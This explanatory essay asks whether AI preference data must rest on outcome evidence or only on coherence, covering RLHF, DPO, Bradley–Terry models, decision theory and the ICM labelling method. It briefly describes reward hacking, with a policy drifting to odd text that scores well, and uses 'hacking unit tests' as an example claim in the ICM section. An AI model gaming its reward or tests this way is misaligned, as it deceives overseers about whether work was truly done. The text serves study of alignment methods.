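# Outcome evidence or coherence: what preference data for AI training must rest on

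## What preference data are and what the two requirements ask

Preference data record which of two or more outputs a judge prefers, and AI developers use them as a training signal. The judge may be another AI model or a person, called an annotator. The systems trained this way are mostly large language models, which first learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. After this first stage, called pretraining, a model tends to continue a text rather than answer a question, so developers train it further. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides this further training into three kinds: imitation of well-written answers, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which are scores that an automatic check computes, for instance by running a test suite or comparing the output with a known answer.

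Developers turned to preferences because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question. It is also far easier to tell which of two answers is better than to write a good one, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book.

There are two possible requirements for preferences used in training. Coherence requires that the judgements contain no contradictions or cycles, and that the same question get the same answer when it is asked again. Outcome evidence requires somebody to have gathered information about what followed, or would follow, from using an output, independently of the impression the output makes. A judge can meet either requirement while failing the other.

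### From a choice to a trained model

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give an example of a preference pair in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests apologizing, mentioning unexpected difficulties and offering a new date. The other suggests saying that he was busy and that professors have to deal with it. Zeng and colleagues mark the apology as the preferred answer because it fits common values of politeness and professionalism. The record contains the question, the two answers and the choice, but not the professor's reply.

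*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, and it gave the recipe for training a model on such records its familiar form. About 40 hired contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some of which they had made up themselves, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model is a network that gives any output a numerical score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, with scores from the reward model instead of human labels.

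Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. This result only measures preference, but Ouyang and colleagues also counted how often the models made up information on tasks where the answer should rest only on the text supplied. InstructGPT did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They claimed only to have aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

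Annotators often record more detail than training uses. Many interfaces offer a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early work used eight points to rule out ties, but Lambert reports that developers reduced these ratings to a choice between A and B for the reward model. Other interfaces have annotators score each answer separately, and developers can then pair the highest-scoring answer with a random lower one. In every case, "better" means better than the alternative on the screen, so the record looks the same whether both answers are right or both are wrong.

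In the reinforcement learning stage the language model (the policy, in the jargon) writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In symbols, the policy π maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions lie and β sets the price of drift. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from. Without the penalty the policy can wander off to strange text that happens to score well, a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in ways the designers did not want.

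Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known result that, for any reward r, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward, they found that an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the new policy and under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so developers can train the policy directly on the pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and updates are largest where the policy's implied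 ranking is most wrong.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Both routes need a rule that links scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and sets

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reward model that gives two answers equal scores assigns each a 50% probability of being preferred. It learns by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the annotator's choice. This loss is about 0.13 if the model scored the preferred answer two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if two points lower.

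The formula determines how often annotators should choose A over C from the rates for the other two pairs, even if no one has compared A with C. Suppose annotators choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. Odds of 70 to 30 correspond to a score gap of ln(7/3), about 0.85. Gaps add, so A's score is about 1.69 higher than C's, and the odds multiply to 49 to 9. A's chance of beating C must then be 49/58, about 84.5%.

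If annotators do compare A and C, and choose A only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all the results. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting scores predict roughly 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 70% for A over C. Each prediction is about ten points off, even though the majority preferences don't contradict each other.

Only differences between scores affect the predicted choices, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Rafailov and colleagues show that even adding a different amount for each prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Two dreadful answers can therefore have the same gap in score as two excellent ones, and the comparisons alone don't establish how good either pair is in absolute terms.

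*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about annotators under which the formula holds. Each answer has a fixed true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to that value and picks whichever answer comes out higher. The differences between biases follow the logistic distribution, a particular bell-shaped curve. Under these assumptions, a given annotator always makes the same choice between A and B, and the 30% who chose B are different people from those who chose A. The same formula can also be derived by assuming that chance enters each comparison, so that the same person might choose differently tomorrow. The shape of the curve matters less. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one, as in an older model due to Thurstone, moves the figure in the example from 84.5% to about 85.3%.

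Sun and colleagues also point out that preference data are sparse. A public arena where people compare chatbots collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, the items compared are single answers, and each is typically compared with one other answer, once, so a dataset of N answers has N/2 comparisons. The reward model can still learn because it generalises from text features in other pairs, but the score of any particular answer depends mostly on that generalisation.

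### Coherence and correspondence as standards of judgement

Psychologists faced a similar question well before language models. Kenneth Hammond distinguished two standards for assessing human judgement. Dunwoody (2009) quotes his 1996 definitions in *Introduction to the special issue*, which introduces a collection of papers on the distinction. Correspondence is empirical accuracy, meaning whether the judgement matched what happened, even if no one can justify how the judge reached it. Coherence is internal consistency, which researchers examine "irrespective of whether the judgment is empirically accurate". A forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance and no rain a 10% chance every day in a desert is coherent but badly wrong. Hammond argued that conclusions about human competence depend on which standard is used, because people often look irrational on tests of coherence but well adapted on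 tests of correspondence.

Sometimes the facts needed to test correspondence are unavailable. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, call coherence and correspondence gold standards, and propose "silver standards" for such cases, under which a good judge should at least treat like cases alike and unlike cases differently. They cite an experiment in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 patients described on paper. Five patients appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates for the same patient were within 10 percentage points of each other in 62% of cases, and more than 20 points apart in 13%. The patients' actual outcomes were unavailable, so the experiment could measure how consistent the doctors were but not how often they were right. Most preference datasets have much the same limitation.

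The evidence on how the standards relate in practice is mixed. Most studies that Mellers and colleagues review find only weak links between coherence and correspondence. But in several forecasting studies, giving more weight to people who did well on coherence tasks improved the accuracy of the pooled forecast by more than 30% relative to a simple average.

Coherence applies to preference data almost unchanged. Correspondence needs more care, because "this answer is better" is not obviously a prediction that events could prove right or wrong. It may contain predictions, such as that a piece of code will run, but it may also be a matter of taste. Dunwoody argues that Hammond's two standards leave out a third, the pragmatic standard, which is whether a judgement helped somebody reach a goal. Outcome evidence, in the sense used for AI training, covers both correspondence (whether the answer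 was accurate) and the pragmatic standard (whether it served the person who used it).

### Grades of coherence

The weakest demand is that a judge's choice between two answers should not depend on their positions. An annotator who prefers answer A on the left should still prefer it on the right. A standard reward model always meets this demand because it scores each answer separately, so swapping them only flips the sign of the difference between their scores.

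The next condition is that preferences contain no cycles. They must be transitive, meaning that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. As Zeng and colleagues explain, if a judge can compare every pair of answers and obeys transitivity, a reward function that ranks all the answers can represent the judge's preferences, and utility theorems build on conditions of this kind. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that people can break transitivity because different attributes dominate different comparisons. An annotator might prefer A to B for its tone and B to C for its clarity, but C to A because A is so long.

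The annotator should also make the same choice when she sees the pair again a week later, or when someone rephrases the prompt without changing its meaning. How consistent we should expect her to be depends on how we interpret the randomness in the Bradley–Terry model. If it comes from differences between annotators, an annotator who changes her choice has made an error. But if each comparison is itself random, some reversals are normal, especially when the two answers are nearly equal in quality.

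The strictest grade requires the percentages to fit a single score for each response. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C 84.5% of the time, so 60% would not fit. The grades are not strictly nested. An annotator who repeats the same cycle every week passes the test of repetition but fails the test for cycles.

Dunwoody proposes to separate coherence within one person from coherence between people. The distinction matters for pooled preference data because annotators who are each coherent can be incoherent as a group. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator's preferences are transitive, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model with one score per answer fits these data best by giving all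 three answers the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance for each answer in every pair. Raheja and Pochhi cite a related result that when annotators differ in type, comparisons of two answers at a time are not enough to recover which types there are.

A dataset may look coherent only because its design cannot reveal inconsistency. If each answer appears in only one comparison, no cycle can occur and no comparison is repeated. If annotators rank four answers in a list, as in the InstructGPT interface, the format rules out cycles. A reward model's scores cannot reveal cycles either, because they put the answers in order even if the annotators' choices contained cycles. To measure annotators' inconsistency, researchers have to deliberately include repeated comparisons, pairs shown in reversed order, and all three pairings within sets of three answers.

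### Grades of outcome evidence

The most direct evidence is an observed consequence, such as whether the professor grants the extension after the student sends the email. This evidence is slow to gather and often private, and a single result may depend a lot on luck. It also normally covers only the answer the student used, so we can only guess what the other answer would have led to. Users can provide such evidence by reporting a week later that the advice failed. If they click a thumbs-up button on first reading, the click records only their impression of the answer.

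An automatic check takes less work and can be applied to every answer in the set. A program can run code against tests or compare a mathematical result with the known solution. Lambert describes how developers use such checks to build preference pairs, with a correct answer as the preferred one and an incorrect answer as the rejected one. He also gives a simpler example, a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. Software can check the first letter of each sentence but not whether the poem is good. Similarly, a program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody thought to include.

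Pairs of this kind go into the same loss function as any others. Lambert points out that a model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers is technically still a Bradley–Terry model. Requiring outcome evidence therefore restricts where a label can come from without changing the mathematics of training.

When nobody can wait for the consequence or write a check, developers can simulate the consequence. For example, another model might play the professor and reply to each version of the email, and the annotator would read the replies before choosing. A judgement made after seeing real or simulated consequences is called a hindsight rating, to distinguish it from a foresight rating, which is made before anybody knows the consequences. Simulated consequences are only as good as the simulator. If the simulated professor is too forgiving, the annotator learns how the simulator responds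 but very little about how professors would.

The mildest form of the outcome-evidence requirement gives the annotator sources, such as a university's rules on late work or the medical guideline that an answer claims to follow. She still doesn't see what happens when someone follows the answer, but she can check it against a source instead of relying only on how fluent it sounds. A good source may settle a factual question. For advice, it helps her narrow down what is likely to happen, but she still has to judge the rest.

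### Four positions on what the data must rest on

On one view, coherence is all we can require of preference data, because a person's preference can be checked only against that person's other preferences. A more technical proposal is to derive the labels from a pretrained model's own coherence. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), for example, is an algorithm that searches for labels that are free of contradiction and mutually predictable according to the model, meaning that it can infer each label well from all the others. Others hold that labels need evidence about outcomes, since a judge who sees only the answer may reward what looks good over what works. Some would instead have judges assess whether an answer was sound on the information available at the time, because luck can make a careless answer turn out well or a careful one turn out badly.

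## The case that preferences need only be coherent

Decision theory is the study of how a person's preferences, beliefs and choices should fit together. The standard version, which many economists share, places almost no limits on what she may prefer, as long as her preferences are consistent with one another. If the same holds for annotators, a developer who has removed the contradictions from a preference dataset has done all that anyone could reasonably ask.

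### Why a preference might have nothing to answer to

The usual starting point is David Hume's argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). A belief represents something, and it is false if it doesn't match what it represents. The belief that a bridge is sound, for example, is false if the bridge is rotten. Hume held that a passion, his word for desires and emotions alike, "contains not any representative quality". Being angry is a state a person is in, like being thirsty or being more than five feet tall. Since a desire represents nothing, it cannot be false. Hume accepted that it is therefore not contrary to reason for someone to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger.

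In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert describes asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhyming couplets about a fish who finds endless wonders in her bowl. The other wrote looser verses about a fish with a three-second memory, for whom every lap feels new. Lambert contrasts choosing between them with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer. No fact about goldfish or poetry could show that an annotator who picks the couplets is wrong. We could only fault her for being inconsistent with her other choices, for instance if she picked the looser poem from the same pair yesterday.

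Hume did not require preferences to be consistent. He thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is the lesser good. His argument therefore removes one standard for preferences without supplying another. The demand for coherence came largely from twentieth-century theorists who wanted to measure preferences with numbers and had to work out when that is possible.

### What the representation theorems assume and deliver

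A representation theorem gives conditions under which numbers can stand in for someone's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts with a theorem that needs only two conditions. Completeness means that, of any two options, the person finds at least one to be at least as good as the other. The other condition is transitivity, applied here to "at least as good as" so that it also covers ties. For a finite set of options, both conditions hold exactly when there is a function u, called a utility function, such that

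u(A) ≤ u(B) whenever she finds B at least as good as A, and only then.

To see why, we can list for each option every option it is at least as good as, including itself, and use the length of that list as its score. If B is at least as good as A, then by transitivity B's list includes everything on A's list, so B's score is at least as high. If B is not at least as good as A, then by completeness A is at least as good as B. A's list then includes everything on B's list, plus A itself, which is not on B's list, so A's score is higher.

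These scores give only the order of the options. An example from the encyclopedia shows why they shouldn't be averaged. An even chance of options scored 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats an even chance of options scored 0 and 5, at 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order, but the second gamble now averages 5 and beats the first. Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, which is an average, so a ranking of answers alone does not determine what a policy should do.

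In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used preferences over lotteries to get meaningful distances between options, as Ramsey (1931) had done in *Truth and probability*. Suppose someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three-quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok scores 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if we set them at 1 and 5.

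The method works if she obeys two more conditions. Continuity means that whenever B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people reject this at first, because they would accept no risk of death for ten dollars. But the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence means that if B is at least as good as A, replacing A with B as a prize in a lottery, and leaving the rest alone, never makes the lottery worse. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person meets all four conditions exactly when some utility function u exists such that she ranks every lottery L by its expected utility,

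EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

where each p is the probability of the outcome O beside it. Only the zero point and the unit of u remain arbitrary. She need not do any of this arithmetic, or even have heard of utility. As *Decision Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, explains, rational people merely act as if they maximised it.

The theorem supports the coherence view because it derives a numerical scale from conditions on how preferences fit together, without requiring anyone to check a preference against the world. Lambert writes that in theory it justifies designers in building reward functions, although he doubts that its assumptions hold for human feedback.

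The scores that developers compute also differ from the scale in the theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the distance between outcomes by the risks a person would accept, whereas the Bradley–Terry model measures it by how often annotators choose each answer. Suppose every annotator thinks A is slightly better than B and always picks it. The fitted gap between their scores then grows without limit, even though nobody would accept much risk to get A instead of B. The two scales agree only if the log-odds of annotators choosing the better answer rise in proportion to the difference in value.

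Pooling different people's preferences is also difficult. Two people can rank the three holidays alike and accept the same odds, even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other dislikes all three but Cardiff least. Their utility functions do not show whose preference is stronger, so the theorem gives no rule for combining them.

### Money pumps and how to avoid them

The standard argument that preferences should be transitive is the money pump. Suppose a woman has A, finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. She should be willing to trade A for B, then B for C, and then C plus a dollar for A. She agreed to every trade, but she now has what she started with and one dollar less. A trader could repeat the process until she had no money left.

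The argument works only if she considers one trade at a time. Suppose she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. She knows all three offers in advance, and the trading stops as soon as she refuses one. While holding B, she can see that accepting C will lead her to pay a dollar for A. She is therefore choosing between B and A minus a dollar. Because she prefers B to A, she keeps B and her money. Decision theorists call this backward planning "sophisticated choice". It defeats the simple pump, although Johan Gustafsson has since revised the argument and defended it more extensively than anyone else.

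Gustafsson begins with completeness and uses it to derive the other conditions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute that first step. They imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure country with no political freedom. She may be unable to rank them, yet not find them equally good. A third option, the democratic country with slightly lower pay, is plainly worse than the first. She swaps the democratic country for the secure one, which is no worse as far as she can tell. Because she cannot rank the secure country against the lower-paid democratic one either, she swaps again and ends up with a worse option than she started with.

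The main reply, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from Elliott Thornley, is that she can protect herself by never accepting an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the original democracy, she refuses the lower-paid version. Petersen has stated such a rule formally and shown that it keeps people with incomplete preferences safe from money pumps. Many decision theorists now require only that the gaps in a person's preferences can be filled without breaking transitivity. According to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we often neither have nor need complete preferences in everyday life.

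Annotation interfaces usually hide such gaps. If an annotator must choose A or B, she produces a complete ranking whether or not she has one. A button for ties does not solve the problem, because any small improvement to one of two tied answers should make it the winner, but may change nothing if she cannot rank them at all, just as the difference in pay did not help the woman choose between democracy and security. The money-pump arguments therefore support a weaker requirement than the one developers impose when they fit a single score to each answer.

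Nobody trades with an annotator, so she loses no money if her labels form a cycle. The cycle is a problem for the developer, because no set of scores can reproduce it.

### Preferences over means and preferences over ends

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with known probabilities, but most choices do not. Leonard Savage dealt with this in 1954 by separating three things. States are the facts that a person cannot control, such as whether it will rain. Outcomes are what she cares about, such as a comfortable walk. An act, such as taking an umbrella, assigns an outcome to each state. Savage proved that if her preferences over acts obey his conditions, we can represent them as maximising

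U(f) = P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + …

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. The function P represents her beliefs as probabilities, and u represents how much she values each outcome. To see how preferences can reveal beliefs, offer her a prize if a coin lands heads or the same prize if it lands tails. If she prefers to bet on heads, she presumably thinks heads more likely.

So on the coherence theorists' own account, a preference between acts depends partly on beliefs, and Hume's argument does not protect beliefs from criticism. *The Next Swan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Ramsey's description of a belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer", and a map can be wrong. Ramsey showed that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability is open to a set of bets that she is sure to lose. But he distinguished this "lesser logic" of consistency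 from a larger logic of discovery. Someone with consistent probabilities avoids those bets but can still misjudge the chance of rain and get wet.

Savage's equation lets us say exactly when a preference can be mistaken. A person prefers one option as a means to something else if some change in her probabilities P, with her values u held fixed, would reverse her preference. Such a preference is mistaken if the true probabilities would reverse it. If no change in P would reverse her preference, she prefers the option as an end, and no facts could show that her preference is mistaken. Hume made the same distinction when he called our willing of actions as means "only secondary", because it rests on a belief that they will cause what we want. Once we discover that they won't, we stop caring about them.

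An annotator might compare two answers to a man with a cold, one recommending antibiotics and the other rest. She wants him to get better, and she believes he has an 80% chance of recovering within a week on antibiotics and a 60% chance with rest. Her preference for the antibiotics answer follows from what she wants and believes, and it may be consistent with every other label she has given. But antibiotics do not act on the viruses that cause colds, so his chance is 60% either way, and the drugs may upset his stomach. If she knew this, she would choose rest, though she would still want the same thing for him. The annotator who likes the rhyming goldfish poem for its own sake is not relying on an estimate like this that could be corrected.

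However, a preference about poetry can also depend on a prediction. If the same annotator picks the couplets because she thinks the user will like them, she may be wrong, since the user may hate couplets. Even our own ends may rest on beliefs. Hume observed that he might long for a fruit because he expected it to taste excellent, and would stop longing for it if someone convinced him otherwise. A medical choice, meanwhile, may involve a pure question of ends, such as how much discomfort a month of life is worth.

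A coherent person revises her beliefs consistently when evidence arrives, so a coherence theorist might answer that coherence covers this too. But an annotator who has never seen the evidence can't revise her beliefs in light of it. The theory also gives her a reason to look for it, since I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on her decision. Suppose treatment X cures 60% of patients, while Y cures either 90% or 10%, and she thinks the two figures for Y equally likely. Y's average is 50%, so without further evidence she recommends X. If she could first find out which figure is right, she would recommend Y in the good case and X in the bad one, raising the average cure rate by 15 percentage points to 75%. If Y could cure 50% at most, the same evidence would make no difference, because she would recommend X whatever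 she learned.

The labels rarely show whether an error lies in belief or in taste. Someone who picks the antibiotics answer may have ordinary aims and a false belief about colds, or a true belief and an odd wish to see people take pills. Savage could separate belief from value because he assumed preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones. A dataset in which each answer appears in one comparison contains only a tiny fraction of those preferences. A more troubling result from Armstrong and Mindermann, cited by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that even if we favour simple explanations of behaviour, we cannot rule out that people are acting to frustrate their own preferences.

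### Which options count as the same

A coherence requirement can reveal a conflict between judgements only if they are about the same options. The philosopher John Broome objects that coherence rules out nothing until someone decides which options count as the same.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a buyer prefers car B to car A because B is faster, C to B because C is safer, and A to C because A is more beautiful. These preferences form a cycle if the options are just the three cars, but not if each option also includes the comparison in which the car appears. "A, up against a faster car" is then a different option from "A, up against an uglier car". The three comparisons involve six options, each of which appears only once, so the preferences cannot form a cycle.

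Broome's defence of transitivity relies on such redescription. If the comparison changes what the car is like for the buyer, a full description should include that change; otherwise, she has no reason to value the car differently. Transitivity holds in both cases. But if any difference in context can create a new option, no pattern of choices can violate it. An annotator who reverses her choice overnight can claim that the short answer on Monday and the short answer on Tuesday are different options.

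The same move can defend choices that violate independence. In a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between two lotteries with 100 tickets each. One pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between a lottery that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and one that pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest, and many now choose the $2,500 lottery. The two problems differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each problem those tickets pay the same in both lotteries. Independence therefore requires a person to choose the safer lottery both times or the riskier one both times. Broome suggests that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a worse outcome than simply winning nothing, because it comes with regret. If we count the regret as part of the outcome,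 the choices no longer violate independence.

Regret seems a reasonable thing to care about and the day of the week does not, but coherence gives no basis for that judgement. One response is to restrict which differences may count. Some theorists instead accept that any set of preferences can count as coherent, and treat the theory as a way of organising a description of what somebody wants. That may be good enough for an economist, but it would leave a developer with no test, since no dataset could fail.

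In practice, developers limit which differences between options count, usually by treating identical text as the same option. This seems right when only an answer's position on the screen changes. It is less clearly right when an annotator pictures different readers. For a prompt about treating a burn, she might prefer a two-line answer because she pictures someone with a hand under the tap, and later prefer the long answer to the same prompt because she pictures a student. A check for repeated labels would flag her as inconsistent, though she may have been right about each reader. The developer could discard her labels or specify the reader in the prompt, but has to decide which differences matter before measuring incoherence.

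### Outcomes still need somebody to value them

The distinction between means and ends is a strong reason to require outcome evidence wherever a label depends on a prediction. That reason does not extend to judgments about ends, because Savage's equation contains a utility function, u, as well as probabilities, P, and evidence about what follows from an answer cannot determine u.

Hume made the point with a merchant who adds up his accounts. Arithmetic helps him work out how to pay his debts and buy goods, but if he cared about neither, he would have no use for the total. In the same way, learning that one thing causes another cannot move us if we are indifferent to both.

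A trial of two cancer treatments might find that patients on one live for 14 months on average and feel sick throughout, while patients on the other live for 11 months and mostly feel well. Even if the trial established this beyond doubt, it wouldn't settle what an AI model should tell a patient choosing between them. We could ask patients a year later whether they were glad of their choice, but their replies would be further preferences. If those also needed support from outcomes, someone would have to judge how good those outcomes were, and that judgment would be another preference needing support, without end.

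Automatic checks also rest on value judgments. A programmer who writes a test suite has already decided which behaviour matters. If two programs pass every test, and one runs faster while the other is easier to read, the test results do not show which is better.

This argument shows that outcomes can't replace preferences, but it doesn't show that preferences need no evidence about outcomes, because the annotator with a false belief about antibiotics is still wrong. The relative importance of outcome evidence and coherence depends on how widely people share the relevant goals. Nearly everyone wants a cold to go away, so evidence about what works will settle most disagreements about treating one. With the cancer treatments, people who accept all the evidence may still choose differently, and we can reasonably ask little more of each patient's final choice than that it be consistent with her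 other preferences.

### Rejecting preference as the final standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that both sides give preferences too much authority. We can use expected utility theory to work out how to pursue our ends, but not to decide which ends are acceptable. For example, it doesn't settle how to value human and animal lives, or when a democracy may give up equality for efficiency. They also think people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or health, so a developer who treats the preference as the last word overlooks the reasons and values behind it.

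Their most important point for training data is that annotators normally judge answers against a standard, rather than say what they would like for themselves. Developers ask them how well an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind", meaning how good something is as an instance of its type. An annotator who would enjoy being rude to a professor can still recognise the apology as the better email. Because her label is a judgement that the answer meets a standard, it can be wrong even if Hume was right about desires. On this view, when developers say they are aligning a model with preferences, they are really trying to teach it the standards of a role, such as that of a good assistant, using annotators' choices as evidence of what those standards require.

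Some of the standards still depend on outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that to judge whether an action was helpful, we have to estimate what the person was trying to achieve and whether the action helped her achieve it. Other standards call for different evidence. To judge whether a research paper is novel, we have to know the earlier work in the field, but we don't have to wait to see what the paper leads to.

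On the same account, a coherent dataset can mislead. If most annotators do not notice that an image is sexually demeaning, they may consistently label such images harmless, and a model that learns from those labels will do harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators from the people the harm would affect most directly, partly because they tend to know more about its effects. Or suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers may be sincere and consistent, but they are about enjoyment, not about whether the model should generate such stories, all things considered.

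A defender of preferences can ask where the standards come from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people with a stake in a system to negotiate and agree on them, and agreement looks a lot like an indirect form of preference. This would not be a good objection to their view of annotation, though, because those preferences belong to the people who set the standard, and an annotator can still misapply it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim to have a decisive argument, and they allow that a single reward score is adequate for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade one value off against another.

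Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do find a use for coherence. They propose that developers start from a set of human judgements, use formal systems of argument to derive consistent sets of further judgements, and train models on the results. But the same starting judgements may support several consistent sets, since two premises can conflict without either defeating the other. They recommend keeping more than one to avoid dogmatism.

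## The case that a model's own coherence can supply the labels

So far, coherence has been used to test judgements that people have already made. A more ambitious proposal is to have a pretrained language model produce the judgements and to use coherence to choose among them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) worry that people make more mistakes in judging answers as tasks get harder, and that a model trained on their labels learns to copy or exploit those mistakes. They argue that a pretrained model has already learned what people mean by "correct", "truthful" and "helpful" from the vast amount of human writing it was trained on. Developers then only need to draw these concepts out, which the paper calls elicitation.

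Asking a model for labels directly works badly. When asked whether solutions to maths problems were correct, a pretrained Llama model was right 48% of the time, no better than chance. Pretrained models are much better at continuing patterns. If a prompt lists many claims, each marked True or False, the model can often infer the rule behind the marks and apply it to the next claim. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) uses this ability to assess a whole set of labels at once.

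### How ICM scores a set of labels

Each example is a claim that needs the label True or False. For preference data, the claim might be that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. To score a set of labelled claims D, ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms. The total is the mutual predictability of the set:

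P(D) = log p(y₁ | x₁, all other labelled claims) + log p(y₂ | x₂, all other labelled claims) + …

where x is a claim and y its label. The sum is high when one concept familiar to the model accounts for all the labels. If somebody assigned the labels at random, the others would give the model little help in guessing the hidden one.

But a set in which every label is True is also easy to predict. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty, I(D), which counts contradictions between labels. The developer supplies the rules for what counts as a contradiction, and they are very simple. Two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be correct, and A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. The combined score is

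U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability against contradiction. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 if the search is rejecting too many labels.

They illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

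Unit tests are small automatic checks on a program, and hacking them means making them pass without solving the problem. Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4, which leaves four of the sixteen possible labellings. Wen and colleagues give no probabilities for this example, so the ones below are invented to show the arithmetic, which uses natural logarithms and α = 50.

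| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | α × P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 90% | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, True, True, True | 90% | −21.1 | 4 | −25.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 60% | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 20% | −321.9 | 0 | −321.9 |

The all-True labelling contains two contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each pair once in either order. The penalty ranks it below the labelling that favours honesty and correct code. The bottom row favours both honesty and hacking, a combination the model predicts poorly.

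The row that favours both lying and hacking contains no contradiction and follows a single rule as consistently as the winning row, with every label reversed. Logic and simplicity alone would therefore leave the two rows tied. The reversed row loses only because the model has learned from human writing what "harmless" means, and so predicts True beside the claim about honesty.

### How the search works

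With 2,000 claims there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, too many to score. ICM instead searches using a version of simulated annealing, which always accepts a change that improves the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. These worse changes let the search escape from a mediocre set of labels that no single change would improve. The search accepts fewer of them over time.

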